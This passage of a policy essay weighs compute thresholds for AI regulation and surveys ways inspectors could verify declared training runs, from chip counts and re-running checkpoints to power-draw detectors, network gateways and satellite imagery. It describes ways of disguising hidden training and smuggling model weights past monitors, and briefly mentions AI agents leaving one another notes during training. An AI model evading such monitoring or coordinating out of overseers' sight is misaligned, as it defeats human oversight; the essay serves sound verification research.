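The weights *a* and *b* express how much each kind of computation contributes. If they were equal, using 100 times as much computation on each answer would make up for 100 times less training, as in Ansari's example. The paper calls the measure imperfect. A regulator would have trouble applying it because a developer can report the training computation once, but customers decide how long a model works on each problem and may change that later.

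Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that if a model becomes dangerous only when it uses an enormous amount of computation, it may need a large cluster that inspectors are already monitoring. This would help with a system that has to work on a problem for weeks, but not with one that needs only a few extra minutes.

### Whether to raise the thresholds or lower them

The number of models above each threshold is growing quickly, which has led to pressure to raise the thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP in May 2025. The first known model above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. It counted a model and its post-trained variants as one, so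 a law that treats them separately would cover more models.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶ operations. Each year would add more such models than the year before.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who warns of catastrophic risks, also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption of risk. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April 2026, and expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months.

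Supervising two hundred models could be feasible, since the OPCW made 200 industry inspections in 2025. Checking a training run may take much longer than checking a chemical plant, however. A better argument than the number of models for raising the threshold is that a model that led the field in 2023 is now ordinary, and officials have more worrying models to examine.

Training a model to a given level of ability takes less and less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP was worth watching in 2023, a model with the same abilities is still worth watching now, although it needs much less computation. Whether to raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on its purpose. A regulator who wants to watch the most advanced companies should raise it as they advance, but one who wants to keep a particular dangerous ability from spreading should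 lower it, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

### Why one violation may be enough

A country that makes a tonne of sarin above its limit gains only that tonne, which it can use once. To replace it, the country has to make more, which gives inspectors another chance to notice. Small accounting errors also do limited damage, because a missing kilogram can't turn into a thousand kilograms.

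A trained model is different because its weights are easy to copy. Barnett reports that the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Normal training also leaves many copies on different machines, along with saved checkpoints. No one yet knows how a government that promised to delete an illegal model could prove that it had deleted every copy.

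Under the MIRI draft, the largest unmonitored cluster, sixteen H100s, would need five years to train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP. But it could run a much larger model as soon as someone delivered the file, because its chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, enough to hold a one-terabyte model. A laboratory exempt from chemical inspections could not acquire a tonne of nerve agent this way, because a chemical has to be made on site or physically delivered.

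Copies still need chips to run on. A thief with a few chips can run a few copies of a model at most, so the amount of computation still limits some kinds of harm, such as flooding the internet with fraud. It limits other kinds much less, because one copy might be enough to help design a weapon or find a flaw in widely used software.

A quantity limit for AI therefore has to prevent the first violation, whereas the chemical limits can tolerate a few small ones. Barnett and the MIRI draft both conclude that governments should set the threshold well below the point where danger might begin. If they are wrong about the danger, this margin would needlessly rule out useful models. To reduce that harm, the draft includes exceptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, among others, but someone would have to check that an exempt medical model was only a medical model.

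### Alternatives to a fixed amount of computation

The obvious alternative is to test what a model can do. MIRI's researchers would prefer this, but a ban based on test results would take effect only after someone had created the model and perhaps copied its weights. Testing checkpoints during training would help, though a dangerous ability could appear between two checkpoints.

Al Ramiah and colleagues add that a test for known dangers can miss an unknown one. They would instead use tests to adjust the threshold, with an expert panel lowering it when a model matched an earlier model's performance on a broad set of tests with less computation. This division of labour seems sensible, because a panel can tolerate a somewhat inaccurate test better than an inspector deciding whether to stop a particular training run. Tests also suit decisions about release or internal use, since by then there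 is a model to examine.

A law could also set its threshold by company instead of by training run. Unlike California's revenue test, a threshold on spending would cover a start-up with no sales, as well as a company that runs thousands of small experiments without crossing a compute threshold. Accountants know how to audit spending. But a company that already owns its chips spends little extra on another training run, and a state laboratory may not pay market prices. Epoch AI calculates that a dollar buys 49 percent more chip performance each year. At that rate, a fixed spending limit would allow about seven times as much computation after five years, before counting any gains from better training methods.

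A threshold that falls on a schedule would give companies and inspectors time to prepare, but the rate is hard to choose. Over two years, a threefold yearly fall would cut the limit by a factor of 9, while a schedule based on MIRI's high estimate would cut it by a factor of 3,600. The slower schedule might miss dangerous models, and the faster one would soon cover university projects. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that lower thresholds also make hidden facilities harder to find, because a violation then needs fewer chips.

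Instead of following a schedule, officials could revise the threshold as evidence comes in, provided they can act quickly. It took 27 months after the Salisbury attack for Novichok agents to come under the chemical treaty's strictest checks. If the computation needed for a capability falls tenfold a year, it would fall almost 180-fold in that time. The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation. The MIRI draft would go further and let the head of its technical body make urgent changes that take effect at once for 30 days, after which China and the United States would both have to agree.

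Another option is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* found that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the record would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, a convenient number for a small regulator. But each new record would raise the threshold, so older levels of capability would no longer be controlled. A company could also set the record in secret.

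### Computation as a first filter

The AI researcher Sara Hooker makes the sharpest criticism of fixed thresholds. Ansari quotes her as saying that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and she concludes that thresholds written into law are likely to fail. The evidence on efficiency and reasoning models mostly supports her premise.

The defenders largely accept it too. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call the size of a pretraining run only "sometimes a proxy" for risk. They would rather have countries approve AI projects based on a safety case (a reasoned argument that a system is safe), but they think the science is too immature. Al Ramiah and colleagues defend computation because people can count it, it is hard to dispute, and developers know it before they start. Ansari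 concludes that training thresholds are useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look but can't serve as the whole system.

How accurate the filter has to be depends on what happens to the models it catches. If crossing 10²⁵ FLOP means a company must send the Commission a number, a false alarm leads to a few hours of paperwork, and officials can ignore a harmless model. A missed model is more serious, but other rules, such as those requiring incident reports and tests before release, may still catch it. Hooker's criticism is therefore weaker against a duty to notify than against a rule that treats everything below the line as safe.

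The objection that computing power is an imprecise measure is strongest against a ban. Under a ban, a false alarm prevents a useful model from existing, and a dangerous model that the limit misses may be impossible to take back. Supporters of a ban can reply that they don't need a precise measure if they set the limit low enough, but this works only while they also slow the research that makes small training runs more powerful.

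Better measurements could narrow the range between threefold and sixtyfold, and companies could supply much of the missing data by reporting their post-training computation. Even then, nobody would know how much training produces a model that could cause a catastrophe, whereas a chemist can look up a lethal dose of sarin. The answer may be clear only after someone has trained such a model. Until then, the choice between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ is mostly a judgement about how much risk to accept and how much useful work to give up.

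Epoch AI's lists also leave out any model that a company or government has kept secret, so counts based on them can't show how many large training runs there have been. Even for a known model, the computing total may be only what the developer chose to report. A company that declares 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold, may have used that much or several times as much. Someone would have to examine its records, its chips or the model itself to find out.

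## How inspectors could check a declared training run

Suppose the company that declared 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP did the training at a known data centre with 10,000 H100s. If each chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training run took 26 days. Inspectors arrive when the site has been open for 90 days, in which time the chips could have done 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the declared amount. They have to find out whether the training run was as small as the company says, and what the chips did during the other 64 days.

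### What a visit can settle

Counting chips needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start at once, if the host lets them in, by counting the chips in each data centre and installing cameras to check that none leave. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, proposes adding random checks that track chips from the factory to their destruction. Seals on the chip cabinets would show whether anyone had opened them between visits.

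The power supply and wiring limit what a site can do. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about 7 megawatts, plus cooling. A 30-megawatt connection wouldn't prove that the company had hidden chips, since it may plan to expand, but inspectors would want to see what was in the site's other halls.

Wiring matters because the chips in a large training run constantly exchange data. Scher and Thiergart suggest joining chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. Such a group could still answer customers' questions, which requires little data to pass over the slow links, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code. This limit would suit sites that claim only to serve customers, but not those that have declared a training run.

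Inspectors can't tell what chips are computing by visiting a data center. The racks look the same after 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP as after 3 × 10²⁵, and a finished calculation leaves no residue to sample.

### Shavit's scheme

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed making the chips keep a partial record of their work. (Chinchilla is a language model that the AI company DeepMind trained in 2022.) The scheme has five steps.

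1. From time to time, software built into each chip saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, in a form that inspectors can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and read their snapshots. The developer has to show where each snapshot belongs in a declared training run.
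4. Inspectors re-run selected segments of the record on computers that both sides trust, and see whether they get the same weights.
5. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can collect a large number that inspectors never see.

A chip can store a hash of the weights, a short code calculated from them, instead of the weights themselves. Changing a single weight changes the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. An inspector could therefore take thousands of hashes home without learning how the model works.

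The snapshots and the record each make up for a weakness in the other. A snapshot shows that a chip once held a certain model, but not how much training went into it. A record can document one training run perfectly but leave out another.

Inspectors would need to read only a small sample of the chips. If an undeclared training run used 1,000 of the 10,000 chips, a random sample of 29 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it used only 100 chips, the inspectors would need to sample about 300. Runs that use fewer chips are harder to catch this way, but they can also do less computation. In the 64 unexplained days, 100 chips could do only about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. These figures hold only if each chip took a snapshot at the right time and the host could not tamper with it.

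Nobody sells chips with built-in monitoring that a rival government could trust, so the first step is still a proposal. Researchers have made more progress on the re-running and on sensors outside the chip that might partly replace the snapshots.

### Re-running part of the training

*SciCheck* (2026) describes a version of the re-running step designed for checking scientific work. The developer divides the training run into segments, saves a checkpoint at the start of each one, and publishes a combined hash of the checkpoints on a public ledger, which commits the developer to those checkpoints. A random draw then selects the segments to check, using a number that did not exist when the developer published the hash, so the developer can't prepare a few honest segments and invent the rest.

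For each selected segment, the checker loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the training steps with the same data and compares the resulting weights with those the developer declared. The weights rarely match exactly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. If the declaration is accurate, though, the mismatch should be tiny compared with the distance the weights moved during the segment.

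If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and inspectors check *k* at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

With *f* at 1 percent and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

| False segments | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Inspectors need about the same number of checks however long the record is. Dividing the training run into more segments reduces the computation needed to repeat each one, but the developer then has to store more checkpoints. The next table shows this trade-off for our company, assuming that 1 percent of segments are false, inspectors want a 95 percent chance of catching one, and a checkpoint takes up one terabyte.

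| Segments | Storage | Share of the training to repeat | Time on 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 petabyte | 26% | 22 months |
| 10,000 | 10 petabytes | 3% | 11 weeks |
| 100,000 | 100 petabytes | 0.3% | 8 days |

One terabyte is a low estimate, because restarting a training run requires more than the weights. A company that can afford 10,000 H100s could probably still afford the storage, and checking a month of work on 10,000 chips would take only eight days on 100 chips.

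Random checks are much less likely to catch a company that confines its false reporting to one segment. If 99,999 of the 100,000 segments are honest and the other conceals weeks of extra training, 300 random checks would have a 0.3 percent chance of finding it. Inspectors would do better to also check the segments where the weights moved unusually far. Detection also depends on the reliability of each check. If a check recognises a false segment only half the time, the 95 percent chance of success with 300 checks drops to 78 percent.

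Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might construct a convincing record of training that never took place. Researchers have proposed further tests to expose such forgeries, but the problem remains unsolved.

Exact repetition would make forgery harder, because inspectors would no longer have to tolerate small mismatches. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports good progress on this for models in use. A model can already give identical results, down to the last digit, when the hardware and software are the same and the same requests are grouped in the same way. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that does this for a leading model, apparently with little loss of speed. However, the developer would have to log all those conditions, and most developers don't keep such detailed records now.

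### A room that both sides guard

Repeating a segment of the training run requires the weights, data and code, which the company wants to protect. Shavit, like Baker and colleagues, proposes doing this in a trusted cluster, a small data centre that neither side controls alone. The inspectors would supply the computers and guard them against tampering. The host would guard the exits, supervise the operators and limit what leaves the room, ideally to a pass or a fail for each test. It might also line the room with metal to block radio signals.

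Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's managed access rules, the host covers up secrets and inspectors look around them. A trusted cluster goes further by opening all the secrets to inspection while preventing anyone from taking them out of the cluster.

The inspectors also have to trust their own chips. If they use the same model of chip as the host and the host's country designed it, a hidden flaw could falsify the results. Imitating the chip in software on other hardware would avoid this, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that it takes about 10,000 times as much computing. At that rate, 100 H100s would need about nine months to re-run a segment that originally took them 38 minutes. Inspectors could instead have the host convert its code for a different chip and accept a less exact match between the results. The other methods that rely on re-running also need a computing facility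 that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

### What the power supply reveals

Re-running can confirm the 26 days of declared training but doesn't cover the other 64 days. For those, Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the company lists what its chips did and inspectors verify as many entries as they can. The inspectors then work out whether the unverified hours would be enough for a violation. Since every operation takes energy, the electricity meter looks like a good way to check the total.

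Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that on its own it is a poor one. On an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, the most expensive operations used about 25 times as much energy as the cheapest, depending mostly on how precise the arithmetic was. A host could do its declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saved on something else. Let *h* be the share of the chip's maximum capacity that the declared work uses. With the researchers' measurements, the hidden work that a perfect meter could not rule out, as a share of that same capacity, is the smaller of

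2.14*h* + 0.26  and  2(1 − *h*)

The left-hand expression is the energy that honest work could account for, which grows as the chip does more declared work. The right-hand expression is the chip's spare capacity, which shrinks. It starts at 2 because hidden work could use simpler arithmetic that runs twice as fast. The two are equal when declared work uses 42 percent of the chip's capacity. At that point, the hidden work could be as much as 1.16 times what the whole chip could do with the declared kind of arithmetic. Unfortunately, a well-run training run uses about 40 percent of capacity.

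The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit that assumes the most favorable conditions for a cheat. The researchers constructed a schedule that hid 0.41. If inspectors can also re-run the declared work and restrict how the host operates the chips, the limit drops to 0.059. This is a large improvement but may not be enough for a strict treaty. If the same figure applied to our 10,000 H100s, a cheat could hide up to 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, more than four times the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban.

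The pattern of a data centre's power use may be more useful to inspectors than the total. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together, pause to exchange results and start again, about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks this cycle even when it speeds up or slows down. The program needs only a meter on the building's supply that takes two readings a second. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs that a host had passed off as ordinary work for customers, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

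The researchers then tried eight ways of disguising the pulse. The only one that worked hid the training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the program still detected at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the computation a model needed to learn as much by 93 to 267 percent. A cheat would therefore need about two to four times as many chips, which would make the cheating easier for inspectors to detect by counting chips.

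These recordings came from a simulation rather than a working data centre, and other machinery with a similar pulse could set off the alarm. Even so, inspectors could use a meter of this kind to check fairly cheaply whether our company's training stopped after 26 days. If the training did stop then, the 10,000 chips could have done at most 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, running at top speed. That maximum is above the EU's threshold, so the inspectors would still have to re-run some segments to confirm the declared figure.

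### Sensors on individual chips

A sensor nearer the chip picks up much more detail. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program was 97 percent accurate at distinguishing training from the use of a finished model and from work unrelated to AI, even for models that were new to it.

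They also recorded four kinds of disguised training. For each disguise, they trained the program on the other three and tested whether it could detect the one left out. It detected three of the four at least 99 percent of the time, but the hardest only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power when a model updates its weights raised that rate to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

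Inspectors could use the counters already built into every recent Nvidia chip, which report measurements such as temperature, power and memory use, instead of installing probes. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of these counters once a second without slowing the chip. They detected training with about 98 percent accuracy overall, but only 43 percent against the hardest disguise. The bigger problem is that the readings come from the host's own software, which could be altered to report false ones. The counters would therefore suit a domestic regulator overseeing a mostly cooperative company better than two rival states checking each other.

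Both pairs of researchers taught their programs what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tried a monitor that learns only the work the host has declared and raises an alarm at anything else, so inspectors don't have to anticipate every disguise. On one H200 GPU, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

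That is an excellent result for one chip, but at the same rate 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could reasonably ignore an alarm from a single chip and react only when hundreds go off together, since a large training run needs many chips at once. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, and that work might be a weather simulation that somebody forgot to declare.

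The monitor's accuracy depends on the reference recordings it learns from. When Kimpson left out one kind of declared work, the alarm sounded almost constantly while the chip was doing that work, so an inspector would soon notice the mistake. The monitor stopped raising alarms and missed hidden training when the recordings included some training. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings, make them on several days, and regularly test the monitor with training they had arranged themselves. Nuclear inspectors comparing warheads with a reference warhead have a similar problem, because they must first establish that the reference is genuine.

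Sensors could also expose secrets. Researchers have used similar measurements to work out a model's design and to reconstruct what its users typed. But Gargiulo and Kulp's program did almost as well with only one in every 256 readings, which suggests that inspectors could use slower sensors that reveal less.

### Recording what enters and leaves

A hidden training run achieves little if the company can't move the model out of the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would hash all the traffic and send the inspectors only the hashes, while the company kept the original data. The inspectors could later pick hashes at random and ask the company to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check that the declared work produced it. By the sampling formula, 3,200 such requests have a 96 percent chance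 of exposing a company that misreports one record in a thousand.

An optical splitter gives the company a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the company can confirm that they get only hashes. The gateway also overwrites the parts of each message that could carry a hidden signal, using random numbers that neither side can choose alone.

The main remaining gap is that small random variations in the model's answers could conceal data. In the worst case, someone could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a site with 200,000 chips this way in under three days. Exact re-running would narrow this gap considerably. Somebody also has to watch the doors, because a person could carry out the same model on a portable drive. Nobody has built the gateway, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

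Baker and colleagues also propose tapping the cables inside the data centre. The taps would show more of the computation, but the company would have to leave the data unencrypted or hand over the keys. The most thorough taps would require redesigning the hardware that connects the chips.

### Checks built into the chip

Most of these methods would be unnecessary if chips could produce reliable records of their own work. Two of the features this requires already exist in some form. Secure boot is meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved system software. Confidential computing lets a program use data that the computer's owner can't see. Together they could let a chip sign a certificate that identifies the code and data used to produce a set of weights, without revealing either.

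The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that confidential computing slows a small language model by less than 7 percent and a large one hardly at all. It adds that designers achieved this speed partly by giving up protection against physical attack. The lack of physical protection is acceptable for a bank renting chips from a cloud company, but it is a serious weakness when the party suspected of cheating owns the building that houses the chips.

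Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for a treaty. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its versions of these security features and those of its rival AMD. Hardware flaws often can't be fixed without replacing the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Ansari compares three ways of building a meter into the hardware. Adapting counters that chips already have would be cheapest, but engineers designed those to find bugs, not to resist tampering by a government. The second design spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, taking up less than 1 percent of it. The third seals a separate processor in a case with the chip, where it supervises everything that goes in and out. Ansari argues that none of these meters has to be unbreakable. It may be enough that a broken one is obvious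 at the next visit, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use.

| Method | What inspectors receive | What the host must accept | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | Chip counts, wiring, power capacity | Entry, cameras and seals | Usable now |
| Re-running | A pass or fail for each segment | Storing checkpoints and bringing them to a shared facility | Needs the shared facility |
| Meter on the building | Power readings, twice a second or faster | A sealed meter | Simulated |
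| Sensor on each chip | A trace of its current | Sensors in every server; supervised recordings | Tested on single chips |
| Network gateway | Hashes, then checks on selected data | Short delays; storing all traffic | Designed |
| Records on the chip | Signed certificates | New or modified chips | Some parts on sale; secure meters need years |

### How the main plans fit these methods together

Baker and colleagues want six layers of verification, each able to detect violations on its own if the others fail. The three technical layers are features on the chip, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. If three independent layers each had a 60 percent chance of catching a violation, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least one caught it.

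The layers are less independent than assumed in this arithmetic. Taps and sensors may both need the trusted cluster to analyse what they collect, so one flaw in the cluster could defeat both. The layers that rely on people are more clearly separate from the technical ones and are also the closest to ready.

Scher and Thiergart put more weight on access, arguing that if governments let inspectors into data centres, physical inspection can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. This makes their plan quicker to start but harder to agree on, since, as Coe and Vaynman found, access is what rivals are most reluctant to give. Harack and colleagues propose "digital perimeters" that record a cluster's traffic in a form the host can't later change, and Cankaya and colleagues built on that idea.

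| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Immediately | Scher and Thiergart |
| A device added to existing chips to supervise them | Under two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
| Reliable checks on data centre computations | Five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| Meters built into chips | 18 months to four years to develop, then four years to spread | Ansari |

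These estimates are compatible because they cover different stages of the work. A device that works after two years must still be made and installed in data centres around the world, and Scher and Thiergart expect most of their methods to need years of research. Built-in meters would take five and a half to eight years in total, so an agreement signed in 2027 would have to rely on visits, external sensors and people for most of its first decade.

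The plans disagree more clearly about power readings. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought it would be difficult to identify a chip's work from its power use if a determined state was trying to hide it, unless inspectors could see the code for a while. Baker and colleagues made sensors one of their six layers, but acknowledged that important problems were unsolved. In April 2026 Ansari could still find no published study that gave a false alarm rate for detecting training from power use. The autumn's experiments have since produced several such rates, and the results so far favour Baker and colleagues. But the researchers devised the ways of disguising training themselves, and tested them on single chips and in a simulation. A government with a large budget and months to practise against the detector would be much harder to catch.

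### Staff, costs and new chips

If an inspectorate needed 200 people who understood training code, chip security and electrical measurements, finding them would be harder than paying them. Even if it matched AI companies by paying each person $500,000 a year, their salaries would total $100 million a year, which is tiny compared with the cost of replacing chips.

The number of chips to watch is also growing. Analysts expected Nvidia to ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024, up from half a million the year before. Random sampling helps, because the number of chips inspectors must check depends mainly on the share involved in a violation, not on the total. Sensors are harder to scale, because precise monitoring could require one on every chip, or millions in total. Baker and colleagues suggest that one per server rack would be enough if inspectors accepted wider margins of error.

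Kimpson's monitor has to learn each declared kind of work from recordings made on the chip it watches, so new hardware would require new recordings. Software changes could too, and a company that serves dozens of models changes its software constantly. Kimpson's experiments used one small model on one chip, so the effort needed to keep the recordings up to date at a real site is unknown. Inspectors might spend more time approving routine changes than looking for violations.

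The margins of error will also matter more as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, unaccounted computation that is a hundredth of what a dangerous model needs today will be enough to train one in two years. Baker and colleagues therefore think external devices best suit the early years of an agreement, when inspectors can tolerate losing track of a small share of the computing.

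### A verified training run may still be unsafe

Even with perfect answers about the 90 days, the inspectors would not know whether the model is dangerous. Baker and colleagues make this point about technical rules in general, since inspectors may prove that a company stayed under a computation limit without anyone knowing whether that limit was safe. Inspectors could not have predicted from an exact count of the FLOP that OpenAI's agents would begin leaving one another notes in May 2026.

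Verification can still help with safety testing. If inspectors know which weights came out of the training run, a company can't give them a safer model to test instead. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has run a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, in which confidential computing kept both the model and the test questions private. Inspectors would also need to know what to test for, and Scher and Thiergart consider the science of such tests too immature to establish many of the properties that matter.

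Inspectors could learn more from the training record. A reviewer who read what OpenAI's agents did in training, and which attempts earned a reward, might have noticed the trend weeks before July. But those records would reveal far more of a company's methods than a pass-or-fail result from a locked room, and companies and governments that might accept a power meter could well refuse to let inspectors read them.

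## How undeclared training and research could be found

Inspectors can re-run part of a training run or put a meter on a building only if they know where the chips are. A government that meant to break a limit would probably do so at a site it had not declared. Inspectors therefore also have to check that a declaration is complete, which Syria's was not. They could trace each chip from the factory, or they could look for data centres using satellite images, power records and reports from people with inside knowledge.

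Koopmanschap and Barten asked how well these approaches would work as thresholds fall and a violation needs fewer chips. They expect inspectors to keep control of declared sites and newly made chips but lose the ability to find hidden ones.

### Following chips from the factory

New chips would be easier to track than those already sold. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the special memory that AI chips need. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors would follow each AI chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. If this worked, nobody could add new chips to a secret site, and inspectors would only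 have to find the chips sold before the agreement began.

Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI to estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, apparently counted in H100-equivalents. Public information links 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to their owners. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

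An inspector would need to know not only who owns a chip but also where it is and who uses it. Public researchers have located facilities that hold only 15 percent of the stock, though they looked only for large ones. Epoch AI does not track which country most chips are in, and it attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them rather than the AI developer that uses them.

Public chip counts can also be off by as much as an inspector would be trying to detect. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from its "Other" category, and the correction cut its world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. An official inspectorate should do better, because the MIRI draft would give it the manufacturers' sales records, while Epoch AI has to work largely from company earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports.

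American export controls on China give some idea of how well people can track chips that buyers want to hide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's AI computing power. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion, but allows for 10 to 80 percent. The gap between the low and high estimates is enough chips to fill about 130 data centres of 10,000 H100s each.

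Chip accounting would compare the chips a company imported with the chips at its sites, as chemical inspectors compare a site's deliveries with its stock. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia listed about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The comparison does not show where the other 50,000 or so went, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none of them reached China.

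Tracking chips would probably work better under a treaty than the smuggling record suggests. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so American investigators get little help there, whereas treaty members would have to help one another. But if a member government were itself hiding chips, inspectors would get about as little help from it as the investigators now get in China.

The million or so chips that might stay unaccounted for set a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but that limit is far too high to be useful by itself. A million H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days.

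### What satellites and power records can show

A million H100s in one place would be very hard to overlook, because they would draw about 1,300 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones.

A large AI site is easier to spot than a small one mostly because of its cooling. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which are unusual for a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In an American survey, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary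 air conditioning.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is a single small test. Joshua Clymer wrote a program in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Since the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the test doesn't show where in that range the program begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure depends on one analysis, and that someone who tried harder might find smaller sites.

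Electricity records offer a partly independent check. A data centre's load is large and steady, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. Estimates of the number of data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide range from 335 to 1,325, few enough to check one by one. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have large, steady loads, and the United States alone has at least 137 large mining sites. The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors could visit the places with unusually high consumption. This would not work for a site with 100 H100s, which uses 0.1 megawatts, because millions of American businesses use about that much.

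Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than any public researcher can, since they have better images and can intercept communications. A government trying to hide a site may also be able to hide a larger one than the test suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten say they cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Public research has barely examined either possibility, so the real limit could be well above or below 10 megawatts. Each government can ask its own agencies what they can detect, but it will be reluctant to tell a rival, which would have little reason to believe the answer.

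Imagery does give early warning. Construction can take years, and Epoch AI uses a series of satellite pictures to date the clearing of land, the roofing of buildings and the end of the work. Inspectors could therefore ask about a large site before any model was trained there, which matters because deterrence depends on detecting a violation in time. They would still need someone else to tell them what the site was for. Epoch AI says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it.

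### Which thresholds imagery could support

Suppose a government secretly runs a site just below the satellite limit, with 10,000 H100s working at the usual rate. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

| Threshold in FLOP | Proposed or existing use | Time at the hidden site | Could imagery alone support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Approval under the MIRI draft | 42 minutes | No |
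| 10²⁴ | Ban under the MIRI draft | 3 days | No |
| 10²⁵ | European notification; licences in two proposals | 29 days | No |
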